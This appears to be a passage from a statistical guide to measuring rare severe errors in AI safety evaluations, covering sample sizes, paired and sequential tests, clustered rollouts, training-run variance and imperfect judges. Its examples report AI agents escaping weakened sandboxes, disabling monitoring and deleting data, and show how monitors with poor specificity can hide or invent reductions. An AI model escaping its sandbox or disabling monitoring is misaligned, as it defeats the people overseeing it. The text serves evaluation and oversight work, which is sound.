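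Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count. In the plain case, the old model's ten errors contribute 1/10, or 0.10, to the formula, while the new model's three errors contribute 1/3, or 0.33. The more a safety measure reduces errors, the less precisely we can measure its effect, although a large effect is still easier to detect than a small one.

However large the improvement, the test needs a minimum number of cases. Even if the new model never makes a severe error, the old model must make at least six to show that the rate has fallen. To have an 80% chance of that, the test must be large enough for the old model to make 7.9 severe errors on average. If the old model's severe error rate is 1 in 1,000, that means 7,900 cases per model.

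Claims about severe errors are usually relative, such as that the rate has halved, and they take more cases to test when the errors are rarer. Halving a 1% rate removes half a percentage point, while halving a 0.1% rate removes a twentieth of one. If the starting rate falls tenfold, the variance also falls about tenfold, but the squared gap between the two rates falls a hundredfold, so the test needs about ten times as many cases. Win-Vector Blog reaches the same conclusion for estimating a single rate to a given relative precision. Published tables for accuracy scores can give the opposite impression because they show gains of a fixed size, which are easier to detect near 100%, where results vary less. Sabr Research calculates that detecting a two-point gain takes 9,806 questions when accuracy starts at 50%, but only 1,506 when it starts at 95%.

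### An example from November 2026

The required sample can vary widely within one evaluation, depending on which models are compared, as in recent figures from the AI company Anthropic. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that in controlled tests Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. The evaluation had more than 1,800 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

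Suppose each model went through 1,800 independent scenarios once. The sample-size formula then gives very different answers for the three comparisons with Mythos 5.2:

| Compared with | Rates | Approximate number of escapes | Scenarios per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% and 3.1% | 702 and 56 | about 25, allowing for an exact test |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% and 3.1% | 92 and 56 | about 1,540 |
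| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% and 3.1% | 59 and 56 | about 122,000 |

The escape rate fell so much from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 that a few dozen scenarios would have been enough to establish the drop. The difference from Sonnet 5.5 is about the smallest that a test of this size can reliably detect. The difference from Opus 5.5 is three or four scenarios, and the 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.65 to 1.4. The figures therefore support the claim of "fewer sandbox escapes" well when the comparison is with Mythos 5, but they give no good reason to think that Mythos 5.2 escapes less often than Opus 5.5.

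These rates are also much higher than those in the plain case because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes. If real-world rates were a hundred times lower, detecting the same relative drop from Mythos 5 would take a few thousand cases per model, and detecting the drop from Sonnet 5.5 would take about 160,000.

### Showing that the rate fell by at least half

A significant result shows only that the rate fell. To claim that severe errors fell by at least half, a developer must reject every rate ratio of 0.5 or more. At a ratio of exactly 0.5 and equal exposure, each error comes from the new model with probability 0.5/1.5, or one third. The analyst uses this to calculate the probability that the new model would make as few errors as it did, or fewer, and rejects the ratio if that probability is at most 2.5% (a one-sided test). If the new model made no errors, the old model must have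 made at least 10, because (2/3)¹⁰ is 1.7% while (2/3)⁹ is 2.6%. If the new model made three errors, as in the plain case, the old model must have made at least 21.

Showing that the rate has fallen by at least half can take far more cases than showing that it has fallen at all. If the true reduction is 90% from 1 in 1,000, showing any reduction takes about 10,700 cases per model, and showing a reduction of at least half takes about 25,000. If the true reduction is 70%, the two figures are 20,800 and about 120,000. If the true reduction is exactly 50%, no sample is large enough, because the test would have to rule out the true value.

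In OpenAI's comparison, Astra had 34 monitor flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, a measured reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent and correct, the 95% interval for the rate ratio is about 0.3 to 0.7. This is strong evidence that the rate fell, but it does not establish that the rate halved, because the interval includes ratios above 0.5.

A developer may also want to show that a change did no harm, for example when replacing a model with a cheaper one. To do this, the developer has to choose a margin, such as a doubling of the rate, and reject every increase at least that large. A non-significant difference is not enough. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 for both models, ruling out a doubling with 80% power takes about 34,000 cases per model.

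### Running both models on the same prompts

The calculations so far allow each model to have its own set of conversations. Running both on the same prompts is usually better, because neither can get an easier set by luck, and it can also make the test more powerful. Prompts on which both models fail or both succeed favor neither, so McNemar's test, the standard method for such paired results, uses only the prompts where one model fails and the other doesn't. It treats each of those as a coin toss, just as the exact conditional test treats each error.

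Testing both models on the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to compare ordinary accuracy scores. Sabr Research calculates that distinguishing 80% from 82% accuracy takes 6,039 questions with separate samples, but 1,372 with shared questions if the models agree on 93% of them.

For rare errors, high agreement is misleading. In the plain case the two models agree on at least 99.87% of the prompts, almost entirely because both give harmless answers. What matters is how many of the new model's three errors fall on prompts where the old model also failed:

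| Prompts where both fail | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |

If all three overlap, the result becomes significant without a single extra conversation. If none do, pairing gives exactly the same p-value as before.

The expected overlap depends on why the models fail. Miller shows that pairing reduces variance only to the extent that the two models tend to fail on the same questions. If every prompt carries the same small risk and errors arise by chance in sampling, the expected number of shared failures in 10,000 prompts is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.0003, or 0.003, and pairing achieves almost nothing. If instead all the errors come from 20 dangerous prompts, on which the old model fails half the time and the new model 15% of the time, the expected totals are still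 10 and 3, but 1.5 failures are shared on average. The sample needed for 80% power then falls from about 21,000 prompts to about 16,000. Even if the new model failed only where the old one did, the test would need about 11,000.

Pairing is still worth doing, since it takes no extra work when the developer controls the prompts. Anthropic's Siren evaluation, which is separate from the 1,800-scenario evaluation, is one test that allows it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, which gives an agent a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something that would help finish the task outside it. Faisal reports that all six models in the study faced the same fixed set of more than 1,700 scenarios. If a developer publishes only each model's total from such a test, outsiders can't run McNemar's test, because they don't know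 how many failures any two models share. They could run it if the developer also published that number for each pair of models.

### Unequal samples and tests that stop at a set number of errors

Developers often have more data on the old model because it has been in use for longer. The exact conditional test accounts for this by changing the probability in the coin toss. If the error rate has not changed, each error comes from the new model with probability N₁/(N₀ + N₁), the new model's share of the total exposure.

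Suppose the old model made 30 severe errors in 30,000 conversations, the same rate as in the plain case, and the new model again made 3 in 10,000. The new model had a quarter of the conversations, so if the two error rates were equal, it should account for about 8 of the 33 errors. The chance of 3 or fewer would be 2.1%. Doubling that gives a p-value of 0.041, so tripling the old model's data has made the result significant.

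More data on the old model helps only up to a point. Even if the developer knew the old model's error rate exactly, 3 errors where 10 were expected would give a p-value of 0.021. To detect a halving from 1 in 1,000, the new model needs 47,000 cases if the old model has the same number, about 33,000 if the old model has three times as many as the new one, and about 26,000 if data on the old model is unlimited. If the developer has to pay for both samples, a roughly equal split is close to the best. The three-to-one split raises the total from 94,000 cases to about 133,000. The old data must also have come from the same target population and been graded to the same standard.

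These plans also depend on a guess about the old model's error rate. Suppose the developer runs 47,000 cases per model, expecting a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate is 1 in 3,000. The two models will then make about 24 errors in total instead of 71, and the test's power to detect a halving falls to roughly 30%.

One solution is to fix the number of errors in advance instead of the number of cases. The developer alternates between the two models, giving each the same number of conversations, and stops when their combined number of errors reaches the target. For 80% power, the exact test needs 72 errors to detect a halving, 25 to detect a 70% reduction and 9 to detect a 90% reduction. If the rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, collecting 72 errors would take about 48,000 conversations per model on average. If errors are rarer than expected, the test takes longer but keeps its power.

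Under this rule, nobody knows beforehand how long the test will take, and with two very safe models it might never finish, so a developer would normally set a maximum as well. The rule also makes the estimated error rate of a single model slightly too high. If a developer stops testing a model at its tenth error, dividing 10 by the number of cases overestimates the rate by about 11% on average, because the test always ends on an error. Dividing 9 by the number of cases removes nearly all of this bias.

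### Checking the results more than once

It is legitimate to stop at a target set in advance, but not as soon as the result looks good, because each additional test of the data is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance. If the models are equally safe and the analyst tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, the probability of a false finding is about 14%. It is 8% with two tests and 19% with ten.

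The problem can arise even when nobody means to mislead. With a p-value of 0.09, the developer in the plain case might reasonably decide to run another 10,000 conversations per model and then test all the data at the 5% level. But if the developer would have stopped after a significant first result, the two tests give two chances of a false positive, and the overall false positive rate is above 5%.

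Checking more often makes a false finding more likely, even with the cautious exact test. Suppose an analyst reruns the test after every error and stops as soon as the split is significant, at 6–0, 8–1, 10–2, 12–3 or 13–4. If the models are equally safe, the probability of a false finding within the first 17 errors is 9.7%. With no limit on the number of errors, the analyst is certain to reach a false finding eventually.

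Analysts can check the results repeatedly if they plan for it. Pocock's rule for five looks requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% but makes the maximum sample about 23% larger. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a p-value below about 0.000005 at the first look, rising to about 0.041 at the last, and makes the maximum sample only about 3% larger. When errors are rare, this rule will seldom end a test at the first look, because too few errors will have occurred by then.

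With a likelihood ratio, the analyst can check the result after every error. Suppose the developer decides beforehand to test for a 90% reduction. If that reduction is real, each error comes from the old model with probability 10/11; if nothing has changed, the probability is 1/2. The analyst starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.82 (10/11 divided by 1/2) for each error by the old model, and by 0.18 for each error by the new one. If the new model is no safer than the old one, the chance that the score ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however long the test lasts. The score reaches 40 at 7–0, 10–1 or 12–2, which is only one or two more errors by the old model than the 6–0, 8–1 or 10–2 needed in a single planned test. The method loses power if the true reduction is much smaller than the one the developer chose, so it works best when the developer expects a very large effect.

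### Testing many kinds of error

Testing several categories of error raises the chance of a false positive, as looking several times does. OpenAI tracks 11 categories of misbehavior for Astra. If none of the true rates had changed, the categories were independent and each test had exactly a 5% false positive rate, there would be a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of at least one significant difference and a 24% chance of at least one false reduction. Exact tests on rare categories would give fewer false findings, because a category with fewer than six errors cannot reach significance.

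The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 11 categories, the limit becomes 0.45%. If the new model makes no errors in a category, the old model must then make at least 9 for the difference to be significant, instead of 6. Detecting a halving from 1 in 1,000 in one category requires about 81,000 cases per model instead of 47,000. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 11, the next smallest with 5% divided by 10, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit.

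Dividing errors into categories requires corrections and also leaves fewer errors in each category. If the 71 errors that can show a halving of the overall rate were spread evenly over 11 categories, each category would have six or seven. A developer can avoid most of this loss of statistical power by choosing one main measure before the test, such as all errors at severity 3 or above, and treating the categories as secondary. However, a combined total can hide a shift between categories. If data deletion falls from 40 cases to 10 while disabled monitoring rises from 5 to 15, some users may be worse off even though the total falls from 45 to 25.

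How strict the limit should be depends on how the developer will use the result. A developer checking whether a new model has become worse in any category has good reason to use a loose limit and accept some false alarms, because missing a real deterioration could have serious consequences. OpenAI's uncorrected 10% limit for GPT-5.6 Sol makes sense for that purpose. A developer claiming improvement should apply a correction, because a false positive is then the more serious mistake.

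The number of models in a comparison matters in the same way. In the Siren results that Faisal reports, four recent Claude models used outside material in a misaligned way in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. In 1,700 scenarios, that is about 10 cases for the best model and 27 for the worst, and the exact conditional test comparing them gives a p-value of about 0.008. But four models allow six pairwise comparisons, and someone who picks the best and the worst after seeing the results has in effect made all six. Multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this raises it to about 0.046, which is only just significant at the 5% level.

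## When are thousands of test results worth only a few hundred?

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that results are independent, meaning that a failure in one conversation doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Many tests violate this assumption. A developer who is short of prompts may run each one 50 times, make hundreds of prompts from one template by changing the name of a drug, or grade every turn of a long conversation separately. Runs of a dangerous prompt tend to fail together, so the fiftieth run of one prompt adds less information than the first run of another.

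### The design effect

Suppose a test has n prompts with m rollouts each, and the analyst scores each rollout 1 for a severe error and 0 otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of one score, and let ρ be the correlation between two rollouts of the same prompt, known as the intraclass correlation. The m rollouts of one prompt have m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ². The variance of their total is the sum of all of these:

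mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent rollouts would have given mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would estimate the error rate equally well.

With 200 prompts, 50 rollouts each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so 10,000 results are worth about 1,700. The correct confidence interval is √5.9, or about 2.4, times as wide as one that treats the rollouts as independent. Adding rollouts barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed n/ρ, which is 2,000 here. Spreading the same 10,000 rollouts over more prompts helps a great deal:

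| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 50.9 | about 200 |
| 200 | 50 | 5.9 | about 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | about 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

For rare errors, a correlation of 0.1 means strong clustering. If the overall error rate is p and one rollout of a prompt has failed, the chance that another rollout of that prompt fails is p + ρ(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation. At an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 10%, a hundred times the overall rate. If the plain case's 10,000 conversations had been 50 rollouts each of 200 prompts, the old model would still make 10 errors on average, but the standard deviation would be 7.7 instead of 3.2. With 50 rollouts per prompt and separate prompts for each model, detecting a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take about 277,000 results per model instead of 47,000.

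Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. If a developer makes 10,000 prompts from 40 templates, with 250 prompts per template, a correlation of only 0.02 within templates gives a design effect of about 6.

Correcting for clustering is harder when a test finds no errors, because the data contain no information about how strongly errors cluster. Zero errors in 10,000 independent results would give a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the error rate. If the results come from 50 rollouts on each of 200 prompts, and the system fails on dangerous prompts one time in ten (a correlation of about 0.1), the limit is about 0.15%. If it fails on dangerous prompts every time, 50 rollouts are no more informative than one, and the limit is 1.5%, the same as for 200 independent results.

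### Clustered standard errors

Analysts rarely know the correlation in advance, and real clusters differ in size. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which estimates the dependence from the data:

SE = √[SE₀² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)].

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of results, s_ic is the score of result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every pair of results in the same cluster. When results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, but when they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. To compare two models on the same prompts, the analyst applies the method to the differences between their scores.

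Miller measured the effect on three question-answering tests using Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 math questions in ten languages each. Squaring the inflation of the standard error gives the design effect, and so the effective sample size:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Inflation of standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
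| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

For rare errors, the formula simplifies so that the effective number of errors is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared counts in each cluster. Ten errors count as ten if they come from ten different prompts and as one if they all come from the same prompt. If they come from four prompts with 4, 3, 2 and 1 errors, they count as 100/30, or about 3.3. In the earlier example, the new model's 12 bad replies in 3 conversations count as 3 errors if each conversation had four of them.

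The clustered standard error is reliable only when the sample is large. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 clustered questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model did. This model gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate, and estimates the overall rate and the spread between clusters together. A test with thousands of results can have the same problem if all its severe errors come from three or four prompts.

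A simple safeguard when comparing two models is to count each prompt once, recording only which model failed on it more often, and apply McNemar's test to those results. The old model must do worse on at least six prompts for the difference to be significant. This test ignores the size of each difference, so it can miss improvements that a method using the full failure counts would detect.

### More prompts or more rollouts

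The choice between prompts and rollouts depends on where the variation comes from. Let σ_b² be the variance between prompts, meaning how much their true failure probabilities differ, and let σ_w² be the average variance within a prompt, from one rollout to the next. The variance of the measured error rate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm),

and ρ is σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). If the total number of rollouts, nm, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only more prompts can reduce the first. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, therefore recommend using as many different test items as possible before repeating any. In their example, where the variance between items is five times the variance within them, 100 items with 4 runs each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 items with 40 runs each.

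That argument treats new prompts as free, but a prompt that a physician has to write and check may cost far more than a rollout. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, include this cost. If each prompt costs c_p and each rollout costs c_g, the most precise test for a given budget has

m = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_p/c_g)]

rollouts per prompt. With a correlation of 0.1, the first ratio is 9. If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a graded rollout, the best number is 30 rollouts per prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 10.

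More rollouts are also useful when the claim concerns only the prompts in the test. The variance between prompts then adds no uncertainty, and a rollout of an old prompt helps as much as a rollout of a new one. Pooling all rollouts as if they were independent gives the wrong interval for either kind of claim. Zhou and colleagues found that such intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the problems tested.

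Comparing two models on the same prompts also makes rollouts more useful, because much of the variation between prompts cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) found that the remaining variation usually came more from within questions than from between them. If two models score around 50% on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, the smallest gap that separate samples can establish is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question lowers that to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

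For severe errors, the value of extra rollouts depends on how the new model improved. If its failure probability is 30% of the old model's on every prompt, differences between prompts cancel out of the rate ratio, and extra rollouts are as useful as extra prompts. But if training eliminated failures on seven out of ten dangerous prompts and left the other three unchanged, the measured reduction depends on which dangerous prompts are in the test, and only adding more prompts can reduce that uncertainty.

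### Measured variation between rollouts

On ordinary tests, the correlation between rollouts is often much higher than 0.1. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. The median correlation was 0.74, because models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At that correlation, a model's 495 runs per version were worth only about 125 independent ones. With intervals that account for this correlation, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. Unlimited runs of each problem would have made the median model's interval only 14% narrower than a single run would.

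Mustahsan and colleagues ran AI agents 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. They found correlations of 0.50 to 0.71 between runs on the same question, which make the 3,200 runs worth only 70 to 100 independent ones. One of the standard-error formulas in their paper divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. On these data, that would make the confidence intervals about six times too narrow.

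These studies measured success on ordinary tasks, and the correlation for severe errors could be lower. The lowest correlation Mustahsan and colleagues found on another test, GAIA, was 0.30. This was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time. Even at that correlation, 64 runs per question have a design effect of about 20.

Developers sometimes try to remove variation between rollouts by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, it should always choose the likeliest next word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times on 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2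 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not remove the gap. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests can change an early word, after which the runs diverge.

Lowering the temperature can also change the rate being measured. One model in that study solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation, since this can turn variation within questions into variation between questions, and repetition averages out only the first kind. The test could also miss severe errors that users will encounter, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer in 10% of normal rollouts may never do so at temperature 0.

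### What a single rollout per prompt misses

Safety tests show the same instability. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, running each request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that set the random choices in a run) at each of four temperatures. Responses were labelled as refusal, partial help or full compliance, and depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different labels across the 20 runs. Between seeds, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

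For one of the models, a single rollout matched the majority label of all 20 rollouts 92.5% of the time, and three rollouts matched it 95% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three rollouts per prompt, but a majority label is a poor standard for rare severe errors. If a prompt fails in 2 of 20 rollouts, the majority label is "safe" and the two failures are not counted. The analyst should average the failures across rollouts instead of using the majority label.

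*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared 3 rollouts per prompt with 20 to 100, using about 225 safety prompts and four models. Some models that looked similar with 3 rollouts had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two with more. However, the two parts of the study scored answers differently, so the number of rollouts may not explain the whole gap. Broadwater concludes that testing with few rollouts systematically underestimates risk. It does underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, since a prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 94% chance of showing no failures in 3 rollouts, but only a 13% chance in 100. But even one rollout per prompt gives an estimate of the average error rate that is correct on average.

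A test with one rollout per prompt cannot show whether errors are concentrated on a few prompts or spread across many. Suppose one model always fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, while another fails 1 time in 1,000 on every prompt. Both have a severe error rate of 0.1%, but if users try each prompt 100 times, the first model will fail at least once on 0.1% of prompts and the second on 9.5%. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. A harmful behavior with the same pattern would appear on many more prompts over repeated attempts than its single-attempt rate suggests.

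A developer can estimate ρ by rerunning only the prompts that failed. This group overrepresents prompts that fail often, so the average failure rate in the reruns is p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost exactly ρ when errors are rare. In the plain case, running the old model's ten failed prompts 50 more times each would take only 500 rollouts and give a rough estimate. The developer should leave these reruns out of the severe error rate, because the prompts were selected for having failed.

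### One trained model is one observation of the method

If a claim is about a training method, one trained model counts as a single trial, because training involves chance, for example in the order of the training data. Measuring how much the method's results vary requires more training runs with different seeds.

Scores can vary far more between training runs than the error bars on a single model suggest. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that three training runs of one method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a math test. Sampling new answers from one fixed model typically moved its score by about 0.6 percentage points. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), which trained one image generator 25 times and sampled each version 10 times, retraining moved the quality score 3.2 times as much as resampling did. Chance in training can also change whether a method appears to help or hurt. In *Phantom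 Gains* (2026), one method of training a model on its own answers changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points in three runs, while another improved it by 5.6 to 6.9 points every time.

Safety results vary between training runs too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless data five times with different seeds, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open-weight models with two seeds each. The effect was significant in two models with one seed and in five with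 the other. Some of that difference may be noise in the test, since each model answered only 240 prompts, three times each.

Some methods vary less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one kind of fine-tuning five times and got very similar rates of the behavior under study, although it checked only one setting on one model. A developer therefore has to measure the variation for the method and behavior in question.

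The number of training runs needed for each method follows from the usual formula for comparing two averages:

k = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² s²/Δ².

Here s is the standard deviation between training runs and Δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for reinforcement learning. With that much variation, a developer needs 16 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, and about 99 for the same chance of detecting a 2-point gain. The standard deviation must come from separate training runs, because differences between prompts or between stages of one run don't measure how much the results vary from run to run.

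For severe errors, it is more natural to apply the formula to the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 on that scale, so a typical run's error rate is within a factor of about 1.6 of the method's usual rate. Detecting a halving then takes nine or ten training runs of each method, even if the developer measures every model's error rate perfectly. With only three runs of each method, a test that only ranks the models by error rate cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if all three new models are safer than all three old ones. With four runs of each, the lowest possible p-value is 0.029.

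Few developers can afford to train a large model this many times. *SHARD* (2026), which introduces a safety-training method, sampled new answers from its trained models instead of retraining them, but acknowledges that this is no substitute. Another option is to repeat the training on smaller models, which costs less.

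## How do grading mistakes distort a measured reduction?

The counts so far assume that the judge grading the outputs, whether a person or another AI model, flags every severe error and nothing else. In practice, judges miss some severe errors and flag some outputs that don't contain one. A judge's sensitivity is the share of severe errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of other outputs it passes. When severe errors are rare, a judge with 99% specificity can raise far more false flags than there are severe errors.

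### How false flags hide a real reduction

If the true severe error rate is p, the share of outputs that the judge flags is

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p),

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The first term is the severe errors the judge catches, and the second is the harmless outputs it flags by mistake.

Suppose the old model's true rate is 0.1%, as in the plain case, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 10,000 conversations, the judge catches 9 of the 10 severe errors and also flags about 100 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of its 109 flags are real errors. If a new model halves the true rate, the judge catches 4.5 errors on average, but the false flags stay at about 100. The flagged rate falls from 1.089% to 1.045%, a drop of about 4%. If the true rate fell by 70%, as in the plain case, the flagged rate would fall by only about 6%.

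False flags also make a reduction harder to detect, because they add random variation to both counts. Detecting a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 conversations per model with perfect grading and about 840,000 with this judge.

Missed errors are less of a problem if the judge misses the same share for both models. A judge that raises no false flags and catches 90% of each model's severe errors lowers both counts by 10%, so the rate ratio stays the same. The developer needs only about 11% more conversations to make up for the missed errors. If nobody will check the flags, specificity therefore matters much more than sensitivity.

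### Correcting the flagged rate

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 gives back the true rate of 0.001, or 0.1%. But the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Suppose this set contains 1,000 harmless outputs and the judge flags 10 of them, which gives the specificity of 99%. If it had flagged 8, the corrected error rate would be 0.32%, more than three times too high. If it had flagged 11, the corrected rate would be below zero. Chance alone often moves a count of 10 by three or more.

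Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of outputs the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and severe outputs in the calibration set. When errors are rare, p² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity adds very little to the standard error, but uncertainty about specificity has almost its full effect. With 10,000 judged conversations and 1,000 harmless calibration outputs, the standard error is about 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the error rate.

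Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the rate would take about 200,000 human-graded harmless outputs, even if the judge graded unlimited conversations. People could reach the same precision by grading a random sample of about 16,000 outputs directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition under which a corrected judge makes better use of human grades than direct grading does. At a true rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge needs a specificity above about 99.93%. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition, even though the rates were far from zero, which is where the correction works best. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

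In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. Their test allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, so it has less power than a test that uses the exact rates. The lower the true failure rate, the better the judge must be for the method to beat direct human grading. They warn that their approximations may not hold when failures are rare.

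*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction with a judge that had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative cases (3.2%). The corrected rate was therefore set to zero whenever the flagged rate was below 3.2%. With that judge, a true rate of 0.1% would raise the flagged rate less than 0.1 percentage points above 3.2%.

No correction helps if the grading system flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automated quality gate flagged none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores. A developer therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole grading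 system, including the step that turns a judge's opinion into a counted error.

### When the judge's mistakes differ between models

A more dangerous problem arises when the judge is more accurate on one model than on the other. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of the distortion. For each model, the judge's net error is

b = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se)p,

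the false flags minus the missed errors, as a share of all outputs. The measured difference between two models is wrong by the difference between their values of b. For rare errors, b is almost equal to 1 − Sp, so any gap in specificity passes almost entirely into the result.

In each case below, each model has 10,000 conversations and the old model makes 10 severe errors. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on the old model, and only its accuracy on the new model varies. The last column assumes that people check every flag and make no mistakes.

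| New model's true errors | Judge on the new model | All flags, old and new | Confirmed flags, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | same accuracy | 109 and 109 | 9 and 9 |
| 10 | specificity 99.7% | 109 and 39 | 9 and 9 |
| 10 | sensitivity 30% | 109 and 103 | 9 and 3 |
| 3 | specificity 98.9% | 109 and 113 | 9 and 3 |

In the second row, flags fall by 64% although the new model is no safer. This could happen if it adds more disclaimers and the judge treats disclaimers as a sign of safety. In the last row, a real 70% reduction looks like a slight increase. Checking the flags corrects both results but makes the third row look the same as the fourth. A drop from nine confirmed errors to three can mean that the new model makes fewer severe errors or that the judge misses more of them.

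A very small difference in a monitor's specificity between two models can look like a reduction in errors. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra had 39 fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap equal to 0.07% of the tasks. If the monitor's specificity were 0.07 percentage points higher on Astra, that difference alone could account for the gap.

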